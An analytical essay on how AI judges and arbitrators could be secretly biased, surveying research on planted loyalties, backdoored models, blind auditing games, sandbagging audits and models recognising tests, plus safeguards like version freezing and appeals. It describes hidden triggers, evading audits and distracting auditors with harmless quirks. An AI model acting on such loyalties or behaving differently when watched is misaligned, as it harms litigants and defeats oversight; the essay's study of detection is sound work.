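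A preference can also depend on the system prompt. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models preferred the maker of whichever model they were told they were. Giving them a false identity reversed the preference, and the effect appeared even with a fictional model, Kingo, and its fictional maker, Ramp AI. An auditor therefore learns little from testing the model alone. She needs the operator's full instructions and database, since either could hold the bias.

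Auditors can't replace these tests by reading the rulings, because a model's explanation can omit something that influenced its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) put irrelevant labels on texts and asked models which text was better. On one set of texts, labelling them as written in 2025 or 1950 shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points and Gemini's by 4. The models' explanations mentioned clarity, fluency and completeness, but not the labels.

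### Rare biases

A bias that acts in only one case in 1,000 barely changes the win rate. An auditor needs about 3,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected case, because 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.95. If she doesn't know which of 50 possible parties the model favours, she may need 3,000 tests for each, or 150,000 in all, which would cost only $7,500 at five cents a test.

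The tests can include an affected case without the auditor noticing it. If 15 per cent of rulings change by chance, the 3,000 tests will produce about 450 changed rulings, and perhaps three of them will come from the bias. The auditor can rerun each of the 450 files 20 times with each arrangement of names, which takes another 18,000 runs. If the bias changed a ruling, the difference between the two arrangements should persist across the reruns instead of coming and going.

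A developer that runs the model on its own servers might notice the audit, because thousands of nearly identical disputes with the names swapped don't look like ordinary court cases. A dishonest developer could then turn the bias off until the tests stopped. To reduce this risk, the auditor could mix her tests with real cases over several months, or run the model on her own computers if she can get the weights.

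### How broadly a loyalty acts

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) argues that researchers have neglected secret loyalties, which are hidden objectives that someone plants in an AI to serve a particular person or organisation. The paper counts Grok's habit of looking up Musk's opinions as a relevant case, though xAI says it did not intend this behaviour.

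Kwon and colleagues distinguish loyalties by how broadly something triggers them and how broadly they act. A narrow trigger might be a single phrase, while a model with a broad one looks for an opportunity to help in every case. A narrow action is always the same, whereas a broad one varies with whatever would help most. Applied to a judge that favours the supplier, this gives four possibilities:

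| | Always helps in the same way | Helps in whatever way suits the case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Narrow trigger** | If the contract contains a certain reference number, the model reads the exclusion clause broadly. | If the contract contains that number, the model may read the clause broadly, doubt the customer's witness or reduce the damages. |
| **Broad trigger** | In every case the supplier is party to, the model reads the exclusion clause broadly. | In every case that matters to the supplier, including disputes between strangers that could set a useful precedent, the model picks the most helpful ruling it can defend. |

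Swapping the parties' names would detect the model in the bottom left corner fairly easily. It would miss both models in the top row, because the reference number stays in the file whichever side has the supplier's name. It would detect the bottom right model's favouritism in the supplier's own cases, provided the auditor also compared the sums awarded, but would miss the disputes between strangers, where the supplier's name never appears.

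Exchanging the names would also miss the bribe in the café dispute, because the added sentence about breakdowns helps every supplier. To find it, an auditor would have to exchange the roles. She could write disputes in which a customer relies on the same clause, such as a café owner who failed to collect an order because her van broke down. If the model excuses breakdowns for suppliers but not for customers, it is favouring suppliers.

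In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting government models from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider systematic political bias the least worrying kind of subversion because standard tests detect it relatively easily. They think hidden triggers are already feasible, but current models seem to them incapable of the most sophisticated loyalties, in which a model would scheme for its beneficiary across many situations. A corrupt AI judge would need much less sophistication, since it would only have to recognise one party and interpret ambiguous clauses in that party's favour.

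### Blind auditing exercises

Researchers test audits by hiding something in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. The best-known test is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). The model in that test had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during post-training. It had 52 odd habits that these programs supposedly rewarded, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. The researchers had also trained it to conceal the objective that linked these habits.

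*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the objective, and *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that tens of researcher-hours were not enough for every team. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that in earlier rounds of the game, the tools for looking inside the model worked by helping auditors trace its strange behaviour to the training data. A court that buys a commercial model rarely has that data, and a developer that had planted a bias would have good reason to withhold it.

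An audit of a judge model secretly loyal to one company could run into the same puzzle as the chocolate and the tips. The auditor might notice that the model interprets delivery clauses generously, gives little weight to customers' photographs and awards little for lost trade, without realising that the company gains from all three. The operator could withdraw the model because of these symptoms alone, but would need to identify the company to know whose old cases to reopen first.

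One exercise with one model is weak evidence about audits in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark of 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers used two methods to train the models to show these behaviours and two to train them not to admit it. An automated auditor, itself a language model, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The auditor ran 16 times for every combination of model and auditing tool.

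The auditor named the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0 per cent using the best tool. That tool has a second model write many text fragments for the suspect model to continue outside the usual question-and-answer format, where it may reproduce traces of its training. On the models hardest to audit, the average across all tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

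The benchmark model closest to a corrupt judge gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The auditor rarely caught it by asking questions, and tools for looking inside the model did not help. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation worked, because it kept producing users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the auditor knew what to test. With this tool the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, both of which had the weaker training against disclosure. An auditor of a court model could similarly have it write imaginary claims and check whether one company's name keeps appearing.

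These success rates may be higher than courts could expect. The auditor had ten guesses, and every model had a hidden behaviour to find. The researchers also planted each behaviour with a small amount of extra training, which they say may leave clearer traces than one that developed in other ways. But their automated auditor was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better.

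### Looking inside the model

The audits in this benchmark that relied only on questions and answers were black-box audits. A white-box audit can also examine the model's weights and the numbers it computes as it works. So far, this extra information has helped less than one would expect. In the *AuditBench* tests, white-box tools improved the results for some models and worsened them for others. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the automated auditor often failed to connect a real clue to the right explanation, or wasted time on false clues.

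In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits largely failed to detect secret loyalties when the auditor didn't know the beneficiary, and detected little even when the auditor did.

Several methods published in 2026 compare the suspect model with an earlier version of itself. Kocher and colleagues compare the probabilities that the two versions give to every possible next word in ordinary text. After training on documents about baking cakes, for example, a model may give the word "cake" a higher probability even in unrelated text. In a model with many planted biases, this method pointed to more than a third of them without any targeted questions. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports large gains from a white-box comparison on the *AuditBench* models trained on documents describing their behaviour, but almost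 none on those trained on examples of that behaviour.

Comparisons like these require an earlier version without the hidden loyalty. If a court hired a vendor to adapt a public model, it could use the original as that version. But if the public model's developer planted the loyalty before releasing it, both versions would have it.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to build a reference model instead. The auditor trains a second model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on harmless text. This training includes no examples of any hidden behaviour, so the two models should diverge when something triggers it. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but it must appear in the test files and be absent from the harmless text. In the café dispute, an auditor would have to leave the favoured supplier out of the harmless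 text without knowing which supplier it was.

Another approach trains a model to describe its own habits. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, took hundreds of copies of a model, each with known behaviours, and trained a small add-on that made each copy report its own. They then attached the add-on to models it had not been trained on. On the *AuditBench* models, an auditor using the add-on succeeded 59 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent with the next-best tool and 44 per cent with the best white-box tool. The size of the gain is uncertain, because Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0 per cent for the best of the older tools.

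The results on a copy of the Marks model were more mixed. With the add-on, the model reported 16 of its 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but it never named the objective behind them. The add-on also worked less well on behaviour the model already had when the add-on's training began. In two tests, the model reported such behaviour in 8 and 10 per cent of answers, compared with 22 and 26 per cent when the researchers added it later.

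The reports can be false as well as incomplete. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that Shenoy and colleagues' method consistently reported a wrong behaviour when it missed the real one. Their own method detected all seven of the behaviours they planted and roughly halved the rate of invented reports. But it requires access to the data used for the extra training, which an auditor may not have.

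Anthropic tried to find the hidden objective in the Marks exercise without that data. It used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model describes the activity, a second copy reconstructs the activity from the description, and training rewards both for accuracy. An automated auditor discovered the objective 12 to 15 per cent of the time with this tool and under 3 per cent of the time without it. This is progress on a difficult version of the problem, but most audits still failed, and Anthropic warns that the descriptions are sometimes wrong.

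### Accusing an honest model

An audit that wrongly condemns a court's model could reopen thousands of sound rulings. The UK's AI Security Institute measured this risk in an exercise on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two sandbagging and three honest, and a second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart.

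The auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other, and accused all three honest ones. The first team had given its models harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, which made the honest models look suspicious. The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. Retraining on a single correct answer restored a sandbagging model's full performance, which exposed the one they had missed. But honest models sometimes improved too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly.

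Someone who corrupts a court's model could give it a few strange but harmless habits to distract auditors. A litigant who loses a case decided by an uncorrupted model could also cite its ordinary quirks as evidence of corruption.

Audits do much better when nobody has trained the model to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an automated auditor examined five models at Anthropic. They identified the three that would sabotage the company and cleared the two that wouldn't. None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide, so the result is weaker evidence that audits would catch a model that had.

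A statistical test for favouritism has an advantage over all these methods because the auditor can choose her rate of false accusations in advance. If she assigns the parties' names by coin toss in 780 files and one name wins 440 of them, the result is evidence of favouritism however oddly the model writes. She still has to find the cause, since the model might favour the name only because it resembles that of a famous company with a good reputation.

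### Are loyalties easier to catch than accidental faults?

Kwon and colleagues argue that secret loyalties give defenders a starting point because each one has a particular beneficiary. Misalignment, meaning here a harmful goal that a model acquires by accident, could take almost any form. There are other reasons to think a planted loyalty is easier to defend against, but they were developed with plots against governments in mind, and some are weaker when applied to courts.

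The most important condition for finding a hidden objective is that there are few plausible beneficiaries. Someone worried about a coup might test a model for loyalty to 25 people, such as the leaders of rival states and the heads of AI companies, or to 2,000 if she included everyone able to alter the training. In court, any litigant might be the beneficiary, so the list is far longer.

If an auditor tests an impartial model on 10,000 names at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 500 names will show a bias by chance, roughly half of them in their favour. To keep the risk of even one such false alarm at 5 per cent, she needs a much stricter significance level and about 2,900 files per name to detect a win rate of 55 per cent. That makes 29 million runs, which would cost about $1.5 million at five cents each. A national court system could afford this once, but probably not after every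 update.

Courts can shorten the list, though. Corrupting a model is usually worthwhile only for a party with many disputes or one very large one, and a court can check its own records to see who has many disputes. An operator could also test just the two parties in front of it. For the café dispute, this would mean running 780 stored files with the supplier's name, at a cost of $39, and the result would hold for all the supplier's cases until the model or its instructions changed. A court is better placed to do this than a government, because the parties named in a lawsuit are its most likely beneficiaries. But the model could instead favor someone who isn't named, such as the supplier's insurer, its owner or an investor paying its legal costs.

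Another reason is that a loyalty planted at one company will probably be absent from its competitors' models, so a court can check one developer's model against another's. An accidental fault might appear in all of them, since developers train their models in similar ways. But models without a planted loyalty also disagree. Suppose a loyalty changes 10 rulings in every 1,000, and a second model disagrees with all 10 and with a quarter of the rest. That is roughly how often models disagreed in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's hard cases. The court would have about 258 disagreements to investigate, and only 4 per cent would come from the loyalty. The comparison becomes useful when the court adds up the disagreements and finds that most favour the same party.

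Using models from different developers also fails if the corruption lies outside the models. In the café dispute, the bribed technician worked for the arbitration company and added a sentence to the model's instructions. If the company gave the same instructions to three models from three developers, all three would receive that sentence and could rule for the supplier.

Defenders may also be able to imitate the attack by planting a loyalty in a test model, studying the traces it leaves, and looking for similar traces in the suspect model. Benchmarks such as *AuditBench* do roughly this. Their results suggest that it helps mainly when defenders guess how the attacker trained the model, because tools that worked on models trained one way often failed on models trained another way.

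The buyer of a hidden loyalty will want proof that it works, so some test must reveal it. The auditor can run that test herself if the supplier's name triggers the loyalty, but not if the trigger is a reference number that the buyer knows but she doesn't.

Auditors should also benefit from having to catch an attacker only once. Dismissing or prosecuting the person who planted a loyalty makes him less likely to do it again, whereas correcting an accidental fault doesn't stop the next round of training from producing another. This argument applies fairly well to courts if there is proof of who planted the loyalty. But a supplier that merely benefits from the model's bias can deny having asked for it, and another supplier could still bribe another engineer.

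The last reason concerns the attacker's tools. If planting a sophisticated loyalty requires help from AI research assistants, a developer can search the messages its staff send to those assistants for suspicious instructions, but a court has no access to them. These messages also wouldn't reveal a technician who typed one sentence into the system prompt, although a record of changes to the prompt would.

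The fault that matters most in court is a bias towards one side, and an accidental bias may even be easier to find than one someone has paid for. An accidental bias towards suppliers would show up in ordinary cases, and nobody would have trained the model to conceal it. Someone who pays for a bias can ask for one that appears only in the cases he cares about.

### How auditors examine human judges

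Nobody can rerun a human judge's cases, so researchers have to compare her rulings across different cases. Statistics can still reveal influences that no judge would admit to. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites research which found that judges were less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. In another study it cites, favourable decisions fell by 6.55 per cent when the temperature rose by 10 degrees Fahrenheit.

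Patterns like these emerge only from large numbers of decisions, and the cases may differ in ways the records don't show. An auditor testing a model can assign the names in its cases by coin toss, so the merits can't explain a large difference in win rates. Her evidence about favouritism is much clearer than any statistician could have got from the detention figures for Ciavarella's county, but she still wouldn't know whether anybody had paid for it.

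A judge must list her income and interests on financial disclosure forms, and investigators can look directly for payments by comparing the forms with her bank records. Corrupt judges can lie on the forms, as Ciavarella and Conahan did, but the false forms then become evidence against them. A model has no finances to disclose. The money would go to the engineer who altered the weights, the technician who wrote the instructions or the company that employs them. Financial checks would therefore have to cover many more people, including some who have never heard of the parties.

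Most of the tests in this section resemble undercover investigations in which agents bring a judge staged cases, but an auditor can stage thousands of cases in an afternoon and needs nobody to wear a recording device. The FBI's fake cases worked because the Chicago judges thought they were real. Models may be harder to fool. Anthropic tested whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files, and examined the runs with its tool for describing the model's internal activity. In 16 per cent of the runs, it found signs that Claude had recognised the test, although Claude never mentioned it. In real conversations, the figure was under 1 per cent.

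If a model behaves better when a file looks artificial, an auditor will underestimate its bias. She can reduce this risk by using genuine case files and changing as little as possible. But the model may identify the supplier from its standard contract, its address or the layout of its delivery notes. She would have to change those too, and each change makes the file look a little less genuine.

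## Does a human reviewer or a right of appeal stop a corrupted system?

If an audit misses a bias, the person who signs the ruling might still catch it, and so might a court afterwards. Both are fairly good at stopping absurd rulings, but anyone who corrupts a model with some care will aim for rulings that look ordinary.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit, has handled more than eight million disputes since 1926. It built its AI arbitrator with QuantumBlack, part of the consulting firm McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards (arbitrators' rulings). Experts labelled further examples, and construction lawyers and arbitrators gave feedback throughout testing, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). The service opened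 in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* and Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* describe how a case proceeds:

1. Both parties agree to use the system. If either refuses, they get an ordinary arbitration.
2. The claimant pays $2,500, and both sides submit arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
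3. The software summarises what they submitted, and the parties correct its summaries.
4. The software picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster. She discloses any conflicts of interest, and either party can reject her.
5. The software summarises the key issues, which the arbitrator can edit, and then analyses them.
6. The software drafts an award. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite it before she issues it.

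The parties never see the analysis or the draft award. In a system like this, the café owner could correct a summary that gave the wrong delivery date. But she would learn how the software had interpreted "transport disruption" only from the final award, after she had lost. Even then, she couldn't tell which words came from the software.

The American Arbitration Association says a committee oversees its AI arbitrator's compliance, ethics and output (*Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*). The association also says that the software analyses only what the parties submit, and that it evaluates the software's performance for reliability and bias (*AI Arbitrator*, 2026).

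By December 2026 the service also took commercial disputes, still limited to two parties and documents only. The association advertises savings of 35 to 45 per cent and results 20 to 25 per cent sooner, but does not say alongside those figures how many cases the system has handled or how often arbitrators change the draft. The caseload was probably small at first. Just after the launch, Frank Rossi, the association's chief operating officer, said that documents-only construction cases numbered in the hundreds a year and that he wasn't sure anybody wanted to be the first user (American Arbitration Association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*).

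It is also unclear how much work the human does. Suttle quotes the association's chief technology officer as saying that the whole concept was "to let the AI lead", with a human to review and validate its output. In June 2026 the association called the human role "central" in *The AAA AI Arbitrator*. According to Mondaq's article, the association had not yet published firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review a draft. The human has a narrower task in a Canadian service that ADR Chambers (2026) launched in August, where software reaches the decision and a human arbitrator confirms that the reasoning is sound.

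### Why a reviewer would approve a tilted draft

Suppose the café dispute goes through such a system after the bribed technician has added his sentence about breakdowns of suppliers' own vehicles. The draft award describes the breakdown accurately, quotes the clause, gives two plausible reasons for reading it broadly and rejects the claim. The reviewer checks the dates, the quotation and the citations, and finds no errors. She might have decided the case differently, but she knows sensible arbitrators disagree about such clauses, so she signs.

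The reviewer would have stopped an invented precedent or a sum that didn't add up. She can't recognise a bias towards one side as easily, because it shows only in the pattern of rulings and she sees only a few of them. Suppose that one dispute in five could reasonably go either way, and that an uncorrupted model rules for suppliers in half of these while the corrupted one does so in 70 per cent. A reviewer with 50 drafts a year will see about ten close cases, of which suppliers will win about seven. An uncorrupted model would produce seven or more supplier wins out of ten about 17 per cent of the time, so she has little reason to be suspicious.

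Someone who looked at 1,000 drafts would see suppliers win 140 of the 200 close cases, and the chance of an unbiased model producing that result is far below one in a million. The operator can therefore detect a bias that the reviewer can't, but it has no reason to check if it chose the software because it suits suppliers.

Reviewers may also share leanings that the model learned from past awards. Those awards are often confidential (Gorer 2026, *AI Arbitration*), so outsiders can't easily check them. If construction arbitrators have tended to favour large contractors, a reviewer from the same profession will find the model's drafts normal. Nobody has shown that the association's awards lean this way.

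### How far judges follow algorithmic advice

Critics of human review often cite automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The evidence from courts is less alarming than one might expect. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on mostly American judges who receive scores estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court.

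The best evidence is the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891. Some judges received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on nine factors, and others decided without them. Those who received them followed them 70 per cent of the time, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they misjudged who would reoffend.

That 70 per cent overstates the score's influence, since judges would have made many of the same decisions without it. Suppose a reviewer would agree with half of all drafts on her own judgment, but in a share *d* of cases she defers to the draft regardless of her own view. She then agrees with *d* + (1 − *d*)/2 of the drafts. If that is 70 per cent, *d* is only 40 per cent. But a supplier who controlled every draft would still win 70 per cent of the close cases instead of 50.

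Other studies also suggest that algorithmic advice has a modest influence on people's decisions. In one laboratory experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people changed their predictions in 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In Virginia, researchers found that judges often departed from a sentencing tool's recommendations, and that the tool's effect shrank over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence doesn't suggest that people rely too much on algorithms.

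This is somewhat reassuring about the risk of a rigged score, but the trial could easily have missed small effects. If its two groups were the same size and the outcome occurred in about 30 per cent of cases, it would reliably have detected only a difference of around six percentage points or more. Even a three-point shift would give a company with 100,000 disputes 3,000 more wins.

Rejecting a draft award also takes more work than disregarding a score, because the reviewer has to write her own reasons, while a judge who disregards a score decides as she would have done without it. Judges can depend heavily on advice in routine work. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of judges who said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. The study is old and the advice came from people, but a recommendation to grant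 or refuse bail is closer to a draft ruling than a risk score is.

Frequent changes to an algorithm's output don't prove that the human review is good. In a study of 62 judges, some improved on the algorithm's recommendations by using relevant information that it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, and were more likely to jail defendants with an address in another state, although this predicted little about misconduct. So even if the American Arbitration Association published how often arbitrators change its drafts, that figure alone wouldn't show whether they were changing the drafts that needed it.

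None of these comparisons set hurried judges against unhurried ones, so they are little guide to review under time pressure. Hybrid systems are likely to create that pressure, because part of the saving comes from having people do less. Rossi said that the association wanted to reduce "human touch points" as far as possible, since this makes the process efficient. The $2,500 fee covers administration and the arbitrator. If the arbitrator received $1,500 of it and charged $400 an hour (both invented figures), she would have under four hours for the whole case. That may be enough to check a simple draft, but many cases would probably take longer to decide afresh.

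### Setting an award aside

A party who loses an American arbitration can ask a court to set the award aside only on narrow grounds. Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act covers awards obtained through corruption or fraud, evident partiality in the arbitrators, and certain kinds of misconduct. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that parties can't add grounds by contract. The café owner therefore couldn't negotiate a clause that let a court set aside any award based on a biased model.

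David Evans, in The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law (2026), argues that these grounds all assume a human decision-maker capable of moral failure, so they don't cover systematic bias in software that decides alone. He calls this the "vacatur gap". He concludes that courts can't enforce any such award under the current Act, but finds the answer less clear when a human reviews a draft.

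Evans seems to overstate the point about corruption. The supplier and the technician are both human, and the Act covers an award that somebody obtained through corruption, whether or not the arbitrator took the money. If the café owner could prove the bribe, she would have a good argument even though the reviewer was honest.

Capture is harder to challenge under the Act, because an arbitration company can choose supplier-friendly software without anyone paying a bribe. The ground of evident partiality concerns the arbitrators, and the one who signed the award may have no connection to any supplier. A lawyer could argue that a biased model functions as a partial arbitrator, but Evans rejects this argument in the second half of his article in The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law (2026). The human signature thus makes the award easier to enforce and directs the inquiry into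 partiality at the signer, who is probably impartial.

Omer Er, a lawyer in New York, suggests another ground for challenge in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report). A party might claim that the arbitrator committed misconduct, or improperly delegated her decision, by letting the software influence it. This claim would probably be more likely to succeed if the party had never agreed to the software. The party wouldn't need to prove that anyone had tampered with the model.

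Time is short on any of these routes. The Act gives a party three months after the award to serve notice of a challenge.

### Proving that a model was partial

The café owner would need the exact version of the model that drafted her award, its instructions and, ideally, a way to test it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a "Catch-22" that she would probably face. A court may refuse her access until she shows why she needs it, which she can't do without access.

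Their clearest evidence comes from TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA in criminal cases. They found 24 proceedings with disputes over access to its source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In one, a California court thought that published descriptions of the method and existing studies were enough for the defence. The program's developer, who had a financial interest in it, had produced much of that material.

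A New Jersey court took the opposite view in *State v. Pickett* (2021), after the defence pointed to a similar program called FST. An audit of FST's source code had revealed an undocumented design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt. The auditors could find it only because a court in an earlier case had ordered the code disclosed. The café owner has no such precedent to cite if she asks to see her arbitration company's prompt.

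A human reviewer can make it even harder to get information about the software. Cen and colleagues found that organisations resist disclosure by saying that people kept the final decision. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), immigration authorities described a program called Chinook as merely a user interface. Chinook showed officers a risk score that another program had calculated, and let them choose from ready-made reasons for refusing a visa. An arbitration company could likewise say that its arbitrator decided the case and that the software's draft is irrelevant.

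The arbitration company may not hold the evidence. If it rents a model, the developer holds the weights and some of the logs. The developer isn't a party to the case, and courts are more reluctant to order outsiders to hand over evidence. The developer may also have updated or withdrawn the model by then. Unless someone was required to keep the old version, the person challenging the decision could test only its replacement.

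Cen and colleagues see a way around some of these obstacles, because one kind of access can often replace another. Someone who can send a model enough questions may not need its weights, and the test that exchanges the parties' names works this way. The American Arbitration Association might already offer close to the necessary access through its Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding simulated decision. According to Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), the simulator uses the same AI reasoning as the AI arbitrator. A consumer group could perhaps submit the same disputes with the names exchanged, if the price and terms allowed it, but it would have to establish that the simulator ran the same version and instructions as the real cases. A company could also use the simulator to rehearse its arguments, and Dechert suggests that parties use it for trial runs.

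Even a convincing test wouldn't show that the reviewer would have ruled differently in the café owner's case without the biased draft.

### Appeals that rely on the same model

Suttle reported in July 2026 that the Quebec courts had annulled an award that appeared to be largely AI-drafted, but did not name the court or give the exact date or the ground. The case is therefore weak evidence of how courts would treat a corrupted draft. If the judge objected to a human arbitrator handing over his work, the ruling might not help parties who had agreed to an AI draft. How the court noticed the AI drafting would also matter, because style or invented citations can reveal that an award was largely machine-written, but probably won't reveal bias in a draft that a competent arbitrator has edited.

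An appeal protects litigants partly because the second judge forms her own view. This protection largely disappears if the higher body uses the same software. Suppose that a model with the technician's sentence in its instructions rules for the supplier in 90 per cent of runs on disputes like the café owner's, while independent arbitrators would split evenly. A café owner who lost would win an appeal to independent arbitrators half the time, but would win an appeal to the same model with the same instructions only 10 per cent of the time, through random variation between runs.

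Using three copies of the model as an appeal panel would make this worse. At least two of them would have to rule for the café owner, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or about 3 per cent. A majority vote can correct one human judge's prejudice, but not a bias that every copy of the model shares.

No court is known to have heard an appeal using the same software that drafted the original ruling. But the AI company Learned Hand already supplies both trial judges in Los Angeles and the Michigan Supreme Court. Although those courts don't hear appeals from each other, a state that bought one tool for all its courts could unintentionally create this overlap. Human appeal judges would reduce the problem only if they did more than read the software's summary.

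### A reviewer who can be punished, and bribed

Defenders of human review can reply that it at least leaves a named person responsible. Evans writes that human arbitrators put their names on their awards, that others can examine their reasoning, and that they can be called to account for misconduct. Nobody bears that kind of responsibility for an award that software makes alone. In the American Arbitration Association's system, the human arbitrator must also disclose any interests before taking the case, and the association could remove an arbitrator who signs without reading from its roster.

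A human reviewer who reliably stops indefensible drafts also limits a briber to influencing close cases. In the earlier example, this would reduce the disputes a supplier could sway from 1,000 to 200. Corrupting the model would then be less valuable and may not be worth the risk.

But the threat of discipline affects only what the reviewer can control, such as whether she reads the file and refuses bribes. It doesn't help her see a bias that no single draft reveals, and it would be unfair to punish her for approving a ruling that many honest arbitrators would have made.

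The reviewing arbitrator's independence also depends on the operator that assigns her cases. An operator captured by suppliers could stop assigning cases to arbitrators who often change draft decisions in customers' favour. It could claim that they work too slowly, and she might never learn the real reason.

A human reviewer can also sell the ruling herself. Let *m* be the chance that the model's draft is corrupt in a given case, *c* the chance that an honest reviewer corrects a corrupt draft, and *h* the chance that somebody has bribed the reviewer. The chance of a corrupt ruling is then *h* + (1 − *h*) × *m* × (1 − *c*), assuming that the two kinds of corruption are independent and that a bribed reviewer always delivers. Suppose *m* is 3 per cent and *c* is 30 per cent. If *h* is 2 per cent, the total is about 4.1 per cent, compared with 3 per cent without a reviewer. If *h* is 0.5 per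 cent, the total is about 2.6 per cent. Roughly, the reviewer reduces corruption only if she corrects corrupt drafts more often than she sells rulings. If the corruption in the drafts is subtle, *c* may be close to zero, and then even a small chance of bribery makes a corrupt ruling more likely than it would be without her.

A bribed reviewer can also use the software as an excuse. If its draft already favours the party who paid her, she can leave it unchanged and later say that she trusted the analysis. If the draft favours the other side, she has to change the result, and the difference between the draft and the award becomes evidence. An investigator could compare the two versions across all her cases to see whether her changes kept helping the same company. Nobody could do this with Maloney or Ciavarella, because there were no drafts to compare with their rulings. Since the parties never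 see the draft, the comparison depends on the arbitration company keeping it and being willing to compare the versions or let someone else do so.

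## Which rules would make capture harder?

Reviewers and appeal courts look at one ruling at a time, so they usually miss a carefully hidden bias. Other safeguards apply earlier, when somebody chooses the model, runs it or checks it. None of these restrains everyone who might bias a model, whether its developer, the state, the company that wrote the contract or a litigant.

### Fixing the version

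A rule that keeps the model at one version stops a developer from changing it between hearings and a company from waiting for an update that suits it. But litigants can rehearse more easily against a model that never changes.

The rule has to make the operator freeze the system prompt, the database of statutes and past rulings, the randomness settings and any filters around the model, as well as the weights. The operator would then publish a digital fingerprint of all these files, which would have exposed the technician's extra sentence in the café dispute.

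A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the operator used the approved files for a particular ruling. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, note that Uber once identified police regulators and showed them a version of its app full of "phantom cars" that never arrived. They want court contracts to limit vendors' ability to treat judges differently from other users.

Somebody would still have to check that vendors comply. An independent body could keep a copy of the whole system and rerun a random share of the cases. If it reran one in 20, and an operator had used a different version in 60 cases, there would be a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) that at least one of those cases was rerun. A single valuable case would have only a 5 per cent chance of being rerun, so the body should rerun every case above a certain sum. Reruns are conclusive only if the operator turned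 off the system's randomness or recorded it, and even then small differences between computers can change a word of the output. Some chips can instead sign a statement of which program they have loaded. The parties would then have to trust the chip's maker, which probably has no stake in their dispute.

The record should include any searches the model made. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 how a federal agency had answered public objections to a change in its rules. It took 18 minutes to search a file of 88,800 comments and write a memorandum. Its log showed that it had retrieved only the top ten results for each search. A judge who read only the memorandum could easily have missed this.

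Storing old versions of a model is cheap. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Keeping computers that can run it costs more, and a developer may refuse to hand over the weights, its most valuable file.

A fixed version also goes out of date as statutes change and people learn how to trick it, and any loyalty already trained into it remains. Operators therefore need to be able to update it. They could announce each new version in advance and use it only for disputes that arise afterwards, so that neither side can choose the version by filing early or late.

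### Telling the parties what decided their case

Ast, George and Dean, writing for Wolters Kluwer, want the record of each case to identify the model and its version, as it would identify a human arbitrator. Parties could then object if the model's known leaning gave them reasonable grounds to suspect an imbalance. This rule would mainly restrain the operator and the company that chose the model. It would also restrain a state if the state had to publish the instructions it gives to its judges' software. It would do less to restrain a developer, who can truthfully name a version without revealing what the model was trained to do.

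The café owner would need to see the instructions too, since the model's name wouldn't reveal the technician's sentence. Operators usually justify secrecy by saying that litigants would exploit the information and competitors would copy it. Either can be true, but an operator with something to hide could also use either as an excuse.

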